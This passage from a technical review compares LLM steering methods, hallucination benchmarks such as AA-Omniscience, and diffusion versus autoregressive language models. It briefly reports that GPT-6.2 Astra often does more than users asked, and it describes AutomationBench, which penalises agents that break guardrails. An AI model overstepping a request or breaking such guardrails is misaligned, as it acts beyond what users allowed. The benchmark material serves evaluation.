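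These experiments disprove the claim that autoregressive models only react to the text so far. However, the planning observed is much more limited than the kind LeCun wants, in which a system predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and picks the best. Teacher forcing may be part of the reason. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, that it weakens the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might increase that pressure, but they didn't test this. Planning increased with size in the Qwen3 models, and none of these studies includes a current frontier model.

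### Steering from inside compared with prompting

If a direction in the hidden state controls a behaviour, developers could in principle adjust that behaviour without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits. An automatic procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, collects hidden states with and without it, and subtracts the average without the trait from the average with it. Subtracting a multiple of the resulting vector from the hidden state suppresses the trait, including one that appeared by accident during fine-tuning. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

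Prompting is the obvious alternative, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared it with steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make two Gemma 2 models work a concept into their replies to unrelated instructions. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a poor result on any of them. A reply graded 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any grade makes the whole score zero. The same study tested how well each method could detect a concept in existing text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

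| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at producing them, so a direction that identifies a concept well may be of little use for steering. Fine-tuning methods also scored below prompting on steering, at between 0.62 and 0.74. Prompting improved from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering made replies follow the instruction less well with every steering method they tested, so a developer who increases the strength to make a concept appear more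 reliably also gets less relevant replies.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders by using poor labels for their features. They relabelled the features with users' tags from Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Performance rose close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but remained below prompting. They first filtered for features likely to affect the output, then kept only those that best matched the tags. Their result therefore applies only to concepts for which a good feature exists, and a developer with a specific requirement may not find one. They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well researchers understand the network, but not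 for a developer choosing the most effective method.

Brzezinka's experiment on Gemma-4-12B better indicates how steering might affect factuality than AxBench, which doesn't grade whether replies are true. Pushing the model towards "familiar" stopped it from declining questions about famous athletes, but also made it invent biographies of athletes who don't exist. A fixed push changes how readily the model answers, but not how well it separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

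Using the familiarity signal to decide whether to let the model answer, before it does, may be more useful than steering. In Brzezinka's comparison of four model families, a probe ranked real names above made-up ones 86% to 93% of the time. The most consistent way to predict which answers about real names would be wrong was to generate five answers and measure how much they disagreed. Disagreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones 76% to 81% of the time, but this method requires the model to answer first.

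## How factual and how steerable released models are

The leading commercial models vary as widely as the open models Brzezinka compared in how readily they decline questions they can't answer. Outsiders generally can't inspect the commercial models' hidden states, so most evidence about them comes from benchmarks, which test many models on the same questions or tasks under the same conditions.

### How a factual test scores answers

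Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience. The test launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business, law and health (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Each model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

The grader marks an answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three scores from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

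$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%. The rate applies only to the other 40 questions, so the model gives about 24 false answers and 16 partial answers or abstentions. Its net score is 60 − 24 = 36. Of its 84 definite answers, 24 are false, or 29%, so a hallucination rate of 59% does not mean that most of the model's answers are false.

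The rate can also go up when a model gets better. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If a later version learns the answers to 30 of the questions the first abstained on, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is now 10/20, or 50%, although it makes no more false statements.

A low rate may also mean that a model knows little. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues explain that a small model can have an advantage because if it knows no Māori, it can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

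### Results from October to December 2026

The table below converts results on v1.1 into answers per 100 questions. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis published the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis ranking for both accuracy and net score.

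| Model (effort) | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 | 44–67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% of questions wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, so its accuracy must be 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is between 65% and 79%.

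GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is about fifteen times that of Gemini 4 Argon, but it gives only six to ten times as many false answers per 100 questions. Argon gives few false answers because it leaves half the questions without a full answer. Fable 5.2 has nearly the same hallucination rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it has the best net score because it answers many more questions correctly than the Gemini models.

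Which model is most factual depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each error. With the three-point penalty used by Kalai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44. With their nine-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 29, ahead of Carbon with 16 and Fable 5.2 with −29. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated those penalties.

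Small differences in hallucination rate mean little, because the rate depends on the choice of questions. On the original test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, on v1.1, Argon's rate was 4% and GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. The corrections may explain part of Argon's fall, because faulty questions cause a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes when it makes few real ones.

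The models don't seem to have gained much by memorising published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions in v1.1 correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

Scores on the original test rose quickly in its first ten months. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three models gave more correct answers than incorrect. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% accuracy and GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed most of GPT-6 Astra's gain to fewer guesses. Its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was only modestly higher.

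### What the differences imply about architecture

OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were almost equally accurate on SimpleQA, but o4-mini almost never abstained. Their hallucination rates by Artificial Analysis' formula would therefore be 99% and 33%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 differed in the same way on AA-Omniscience, though by less. Both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 answered about 39% incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%.

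Comparing the two OpenAI models can't show whether post-training made false answers rarer, because the models may also differ in size, data and the amount of reasoning they do.

Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret because developers disclose so little about their models. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, OpenAI hasn't even disclosed the model's size. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a newsletter article, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, as a mixture-of-experts transformer, which means that only part of the network runs for each token. That description doesn't specify the order in which the model generates text or what Google changed for Gemini 4.

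Comparing one model at different settings avoids this problem. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, and its architecture is presumably the same at both settings. More reasoning may lead the model to attempt questions it would otherwise not answer, and to get some of them wrong. Prompts can have an even larger effect. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost stopped abstaining when told to make its best guess.

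The rate of false answers evidently depends a great deal on which questions a model attempts, since such changes would make little difference if autoregressive generation fixed the rate. This is strong evidence against blaming the architecture for most of the false answers that a typical chatbot gives. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual", because even Argon gives about two false answers per 100 questions, and it answers only half of the questions. A different architecture might achieve Argon's error rate with Fable 5.2's knowledge, but AA-Omniscience can't test that until someone enters a model that uses one.

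The spread among released models raises the standard of proof for any new architecture. Gemini 4 Argon gives about an eighth as many false answers as Claude Opus 5.5, so merely beating Opus 5.5 on that count would be very little evidence for a new architecture. The new model would need to give fewer false answers than Argon at the same accuracy, or answer more questions correctly than Fable 5.2 without making more errors. Ideally, researchers would also compare it with an autoregressive model that had the same training data and post-training.

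Developers now have somewhat more reason to care about abstention. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking that combines nine tests, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. By contrast, most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstention.

These percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users. Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy, so the test overstates the error rate on everyday questions. The test questions are also isolated and have short answers, whereas people hold conversations with chatbots, include false premises in their questions and ask for documents several pages long.

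### Long answers and repeated attempts

GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, tests longer answers. Each of its 100 tasks is a professional question about a long document, and the documents total 4,592 pages. The model receives the full text, so it doesn't have to rely on facts it learned in training. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all the criteria for that task.

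Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%. All-or-nothing marking accounts for much of the gap between these scores and the higher ones for short questions. By LeCun's formula, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. The actual share of criteria met could be lower than 92%, because failures probably cluster in the harder documents.

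An answer can also fail a criterion by leaving something out, even if everything it states is true. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to the newer model omitting key facts more often. Counting only false statements could make such a change look like an improvement, because a model that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

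Testing a model only once per question can also miss inconsistency across similar questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and in four attempts within a family they always succeeded at least once. On average, they succeeded on all four attempts in 85.8% of families. For the weakest model, the share of families with at least one success was 80 percentage points higher than the share with four.

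Occasional, unconnected errors would produce most of the drop for the best models, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right 89% of the time. Such a model will usually answer an easy question correctly, but a company that asks it thousands of times a day will get many wrong answers. The errors are weak evidence about factual knowledge, though, because Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of them to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

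### Following instructions without side effects

The simplest tests of steerability use requirements that a program can check, such as a word count. Artificial Analysis runs one such test, IFBench, which has 294 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint, chosen to differ from those common in training. Each model attempts every prompt five times. Such tests are cheap to run and objective, but an answer can satisfy the constraint and still be useless or false. They also measure only how often a model follows the instruction, not what else it changes in doing so.

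AutomationBench, a benchmark by the software company Zapier, penalizes models for making unwanted changes. Models work in simulated versions of office programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. Suppose a task has four objectives and one guardrail against emailing a certain customer. A model that achieves three objectives and doesn't email the customer scores 75%. If it achieves all four but emails the customer, it scores zero. A program checks the final state of the simulated accounts, so no language model has to judge the result.

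On the 657 private tasks that Artificial Analysis uses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% and GPT-6 Astra 69%. By the end of September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 71% and Gemini 4 Argon led with 78%. The differences are again large for models that probably generate text in much the same way. The score counts both broken guardrails and unfinished objectives against a model, so Argon could have lost its 22% without breaking any guardrails. LeCun's demand for systems that are safe by design concerns the guardrails, so a separate count of broken ones would be more relevant to it.

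Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects in writing. They gave models a text and asked for changes in qualities such as reading difficulty and formality, then measured how far each quality had moved. Suppose both qualities run from 0 to 1, and a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 with no change in formality. The model raises both by 0.3. Three measures then describe the result:

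- *Steering error* is the distance between the text the user asked for and the one the model wrote. Difficulty is 0.1 too low and formality 0.3 too high, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32.
- *Miscalibration* is how far the model undershot or overshot in the requested direction, as a share of the request. Here it is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.
- *Orthogonality* is the movement in directions the user didn't request, as a share of the total movement. Here it is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71. A value of 0 means no side effects, and a value of 1 means that nothing moved in the requested direction.

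Chang and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Steering error and miscalibration improved somewhat within model families, but side effects were severe in every model, with orthogonality values skewed towards 1. They also reworded the prompt to give more detailed instructions, ask the model to reason first, state the target on a scale of 1 to 10, or tell the model what not to change, but each change helped only slightly.

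This is better evidence for LeCun's complaint about controllability than a low score on a test like IFBench would be, because the problem persisted across models and prompts. But it doesn't identify the cause. Difficult texts tend to be formal, so a model trained on human writing may well change both difficulty and formality when a user asks to change only one. The same would apply to a diffusion language model trained on the same writing. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

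Benchmarks of this kind give the model explicit objectives and guardrails, which users often don't, so they would miss a failure to understand an unclear request. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in the Intelligence Index, but in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it often does more than the user asked, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company has more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". These are impressions rather than measurements, and they come from people who chose to comment.

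## Diffusion language models compared with autoregressive ones

LeCun originally blamed hallucination on the order in which autoregressive models generate text, and diffusion language models change that order. Developers built some diffusion models from the weights of an existing autoregressive model, so the two versions start with the same knowledge. Comparing the two versions tests LeCun's claim more directly than comparing commercial chatbots does.

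### Filling in masked text

Most open diffusion models use masked diffusion. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure for iLLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the program picks a masking ratio *t* at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability *t*. The network, a transformer that can use the tokens on both sides of a gap, predicts every hidden token. Training minimises the average of

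$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

Suppose *t* is 0.3 and the masked words in "She won the physics prize in 1903" are "physics" and "1903". If the network gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is (0.69 + 0.92)/0.3, or 5.4. The five visible words add nothing. Dividing by *t* compensates for the fewer terms in lightly masked texts. The average loss is then an upper limit on −log *p* for the whole text, so training still fits the model to the distribution of text, and Kalai and colleagues' bound on invented facts still applies.

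To generate an answer, the program adds a block of masks after the prompt. In each pass, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and leaves the other positions masked. If a user asks for one of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes and its year, three passes might go like this:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| After pass 1 | She won □ □ □ in □ |
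| After pass 2 | She won the □ prize in □ |
| After pass 3 | She won the physics prize in 1903 |

The last pass is risky because Curie won two prizes, for physics in 1903 and for chemistry in 1911. The network computes a separate distribution for each gap. If it gives both subjects and both years a probability of 50% and the program draws the two words independently, half the answers will pair a subject with the wrong year, even though the model has learned both facts. Filling one gap per pass would prevent this, because the network would compute the distribution for the year with "physics" already filled in. But the answer would then take seven passes, as many as an autoregressive model needs.

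### Why many diffusion models cannot revise

A model that works on a whole draft could in principle change an early word to suit a later one. A user could also choose any part of the text in advance, such as the last word of a line, and have the model fill in the rest. Diffusion-LM (2022) was an early attempt to use this flexibility to control the output. It represented words as points in a continuous space, refined random noise into such points and converted them back into words. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, credits it and a similar system, SSD-LM, with showing the potential of diffusion for controllable text. However, Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says that such models often drift to points that match no sensible word, which become incoherent text when converted.

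Standard masked diffusion avoids that problem but cannot change a token once it has replaced a mask. Training doesn't teach the network to spot mistakes either, because the loss covers only masked positions and the visible tokens always come from real text. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) therefore had to train a separate detector to find the words in a summary that needed changing.

Diffusion models also suffer from exposure bias, in which a model continues from its own mistakes. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by developers of diffusion models at Ant Group, describes the problem as "particularly severe" in these models because they fill many positions in parallel. It adds that autoregressive models suffer from it less and can correct themselves by writing out their reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's argument.

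### Hallucination in matched pairs

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with similar autoregressive ones. LLaDA-8B, the predecessor of iLLaDA, has nearly the same architecture and size as Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. Dream-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are a closer match, because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. All four are base models. Guo and Tan set the temperature to zero and gave the diffusion models as many passes as the answer had tokens.

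The evaluation had three tasks. The first had 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, and the second had 250 prompts that called for long answers. The third asked about 2,000 invented species and medicines, for which the correct answer is that the name is unfamiliar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched human annotators' on 88% of a sample.

| Result | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
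|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of those answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Long answers: claims that Wikipedia supports | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Long answers: combined score for accuracy and coverage | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

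The diffusion model did worse in both pairs on nearly every measure. One exception is that, when abstentions are counted separately, Dream gave false answers to about 68% of all the short questions, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5. Dream gave fewer false answers because it declined more questions, and it also got fewer right.

Guo and Tan also varied the number of passes on the long answers, from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's combined score stayed at about 0.27. In practice, LLaDA writes almost from left to right, because the words it predicts with the most confidence are usually the next ones. Dream follows this order less closely. In an answer about the Teton Range, Dream placed the word "Park" while the words just before it were still masked. Dream's score rose with every increase in passes, but even at 1,024 it remained below Qwen2.5's.

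Some of the errors have no close parallel in autoregressive models. Guo and Tan had annotators sort 200 faulty outputs into three types, and some outputs showed more than one:

- *Premature termination* (18% of LLaDA's outputs, 13% of Dream's) is an answer that breaks off, for example when separately written parts do not fit together.
- *Incomplete denoising* (60% and 44%) leaves gaps or repeated fragments. One answer said that a submarine class "had a crew of" and gave no number.
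- *Context intrusion* (38% and 58%) is a sudden change of subject. After giving the common name of a mushroom, one answer went on to explain how to find the area of a triangle.

Many of these outputs are visibly broken, so they would mislead a reader less than a fluent sentence with a false birthday would. The percentages cover only faulty outputs and don't show how much of the overall gap these failures explain.

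The models are also imperfectly matched. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 12 trillion for the later iLLaDA, and its training text differed from LLaMA-3's. Dream's extra training changed the weights it took from Qwen2.5, so it may have lost some knowledge. Guo and Tan tested one way of generating, in which the model fills up to 1,024 positions as a single block. They acknowledge that the models were not trained on such long blocks and might do better with shorter ones.

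Results for instruction-trained diffusion models are mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, treated 39% of invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0. But nearly half of its refusals began with the stock phrase "As of now, there is no", so it may have learned to refuse more readily. The instruction-trained version of Dream reached 95% accuracy on long answers by making only 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5. Post-training evidently affects these scores at least as much as the order of generation does.

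A test with images avoids some of the matching problem by running the same model in two ways. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), 19.6% of the objects that the diffusion model Dimple mentioned in its captions were not in the picture. When Dimple wrote in an autoregressive style, that share fell to 16.2%, and its rate of language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. But Dream-VL, also a diffusion model, had the lowest rate of invented objects of the models tested, 11.7%, so diffusion does not always produce more hallucination.

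The intermediate drafts may also help catch errors. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceDet* that signs of hallucination often appear across several passes. Their detector, which uses those passes, was on average 15.2% better than earlier methods at ranking false answers above true ones.

### Facts learned in one direction

Diffusion models are less prone than autoregressive ones to the *reversal curse*. An autoregressive model that has learned "The capital of France is Paris" can answer "What is the capital of France?" but may fail on "Which country has Paris as its capital?", because it was trained to predict "Paris" after "France" but not "France" after "Paris". A strong model can usually work out the reverse if the fact is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

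Masked diffusion models suffer much less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that random masking sometimes hides "France" and leaves "Paris" visible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because the model learns from the masked sentence to find "France" when "Paris" comes after the gap, but in the reversed question "Paris" comes before it.

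They analysed a network with one layer, where a visible word *B* at position *j* adds the following to the score of a candidate word *A* at a masked position *i*:

$$\text{contribution} = \alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here *Y* is how strongly *B* suggests *A*, regardless of their positions, and α is the attention from the gap to *B*. Suppose *Y* is 4 for "Paris" suggesting "France". If attention is 0.5 in the original order and 0.3 in the reverse, the contributions are 2.0 and 1.2. Training on the original sentence raises *Y*, so it also helps with the reversed question. Jeon and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions about the network, that attention in the two orders tends to rise and fall together. They also found signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA and Dream.

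This advantage comes from training the model to fill gaps using the context on both sides. This training makes facts the model has already learned easier to retrieve, but it cannot supply a fact, such as a birthday, that the training text never gave. It also does not remove the reversal curse completely, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a further method for reducing it in diffusion models.

### How many passes a correct text needs

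Filling several tokens per pass makes diffusion fast, but it also causes mismatches like the one between Curie's subject and year. Suppose a text contains 100 such linked pairs, and the program fills each token in one of *N* passes chosen at random. The two halves of a pair fall in the same pass with probability 1/*N*, and half of those pairs come out wrong. With 50 passes, 1% of pairs are wrong, and the whole text is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A text ten times as long has the same error rate per pair, but the whole text is right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising that to 37% would take 500 passes. LeCun's formula applies here too, except that the error rate depends on the number of passes.

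In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how many passes a diffusion model needs to generate text in simple artificial languages. They proved that if each token depends only on the few before it, the number of passes needed for nearly the best possible fluency does not grow with the text's length. But they also constructed a language with 16 symbols in which more than half of the outputs contain an error unless the number of passes grows at least in proportion to length.

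Their experiments were consistent with the proofs. On artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models matched the fluency of an autoregressive model after about 64 passes. But they still produced some faulty sequences after 2,048 passes, while autoregressive models of the same size produced none. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small diffusion model's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer passes than the answer had tokens. The proofs cover masked models that fill positions at random and never revise them, so newer systems may need fewer passes.

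*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves that the error from filling in tokens in parallel shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of passes, until it reaches a floor set by how well the network predicts masked tokens. So if a model has learned a false date, or no date, more passes will not give the right one.

### Speed and quality in 2026 systems

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is a version of the autoregressive Gemma 4 that generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens instead of masks. In each pass, the program keeps the network's least uncertain predictions, up to a limit on their combined uncertainty, and replaces the others with new random tokens. Any token can change until its block is finished, after which the whole block is fixed.

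DiffusionGemma takes about 12 passes on average to write a block. On one Nvidia H100 chip with a single user, it writes about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using a method that drafts several tokens ahead. Its advantage in total output disappears at around 32 simultaneous users.

DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate from left to right, which allows a comparison of the two orders within one model. These are percentage scores with written reasoning switched on:

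| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

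The same weights scored higher when generating text from left to right than by diffusion on all of the report's 20 tests except IFEval. Switching to diffusion accounts for 15 of the 19 points that DiffusionGemma loses to Gemma 4 on AIME, but retraining accounts for most of the loss on MMLU-Pro. These figures don't show how good a diffusion model could be, since Google DeepMind gave this one relatively little training and optimised it for speed. Its answers are also shorter, so it reasons less before answering. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reports that Google recommends DiffusionGemma where fast responses matter, not where quality is critical.

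iLLaDA's developers trained it from scratch with quality as the aim. As a base model, it averaged 63.9 on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, just above Qwen2.5-7B's 63.3. After instruction training, it scored 67.1 on a similar set, well below Qwen2.5's 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute much of that gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. They also caution that the comparison isn't fully matched. Still, iLLaDA's base scores suggest that diffusion can learn about as well as next-token training at this size, though Qwen2.5 dates from 2024.

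### Models that can edit

Google DeepMind's report gives an example of useful revision. With written reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma had to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the working. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then worked through the steps and corrected the answer to −25. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but changed it to −15 in the next pass and settled on −25 as it filled in the working. Committing to an answer early in this way led to snowballing in Zhang and colleagues' questions about prime numbers. An autoregressive model can also avoid this problem by doing the working first.

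LLaDA2.1 adds editing to masked diffusion. It fills a mask when the probability of the network's top prediction passes a threshold, and it replaces a visible token when the top prediction is a different token whose probability passes a second threshold. Bie and colleagues trained the network to do this by having it restore texts in which random tokens had replaced some of the real ones.

LLaDA2.1 is one of the few models able to edit their own output that have been tested on factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 100-billion-parameter model scored 72.9%, compared with 66.9% for its predecessor, which could not edit, and 69.8% for Ling-flash-2.0, an autoregressive model. The smaller LLaDA2.1 model scored 54.2%, slightly below the 55.6% of its autoregressive counterpart. LLaDA2.1 also had further training, so editing may not be the reason for the improvement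 over its predecessor.

One comparison suggests that letting a diffusion model edit its earlier text doesn't improve its factual recall. Bie and colleagues ran the same weights with and without the ability to edit earlier blocks. In the larger model, editing raised the score on logic puzzles from 84.2% to 88.2% and on a programming test from 44.1% to 46.5%, but the TriviaQA score barely changed, going from 72.55% to 72.45%. Rereading can expose a contradiction in a logic puzzle or a program, but it rarely exposes a wrong trivia answer. TriviaQA also gives no credit for abstaining, so it can't show whether editing leads a model to withdraw a guess.

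Other methods put a mask back over a suspect token instead of replacing it. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes two such methods, ReMDM, which picks tokens to remask at random, and PRISM, which trains an extra part of the network to score them. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao (2026) applied remasking to LLaDA2.1 on Chinese school mathematics. The most common failure was sound reasoning followed by a garbled final answer, and remasking repaired 59% of these cases. The detector in *Detect, Remask, Repair* looks for unsupported words in a summary by comparing it with its source, whereas a model rereading its own trivia answer has no source to check against.

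### Agents and constrained output

Diffusion models have done badly as agents, which must plan over many steps and call tools in an exact format. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including LLaDA and Dream. In simulated households, science experiments and grid worlds, the diffusion models completed between 2% and 7.5% of tasks on average, compared with 45% for the autoregressive Qwen3-8B. They often repeated a failed action three or more times in a row. On tool-calling tasks that took several turns, all four scored zero, while Qwen3-8B scored 12.5%. Many calls had malformed JSON, the structured format the tools expect. The diffusion models were more useful for supporting jobs such as summarising an agent's history or choosing which tools might be relevant.

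Lu and colleagues blame parallel decoding for these failures, but later diffusion models do much better. DiffusionGemma completed 71.5% of the retail tasks in the table above. In Bie and colleagues' tests, LLaDA2.1-mini scored 73.6% on BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark from which Lu and colleagues took their questions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.1%. LLaDA2.1-mini is twice the size of Qwen3-8B, but its score shows that a diffusion model can produce exact formats. Training probably explains much of the older models' failures.

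Diffusion may still suit requirements that concern a whole text, because the program can check a full draft after every pass. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses these checks to steer a model without retraining it. If a text should be about sport and the draft scores too low on that topic, the program raises the probability of words about sport in the next pass, and keeps adjusting as the draft changes. The method met requirements more often in steering text towards a topic, designing molecules and compiling playlists, while preserving quality. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) added a search over candidate drafts and found similar improvements in designing biological sequences and in symbolic reasoning.

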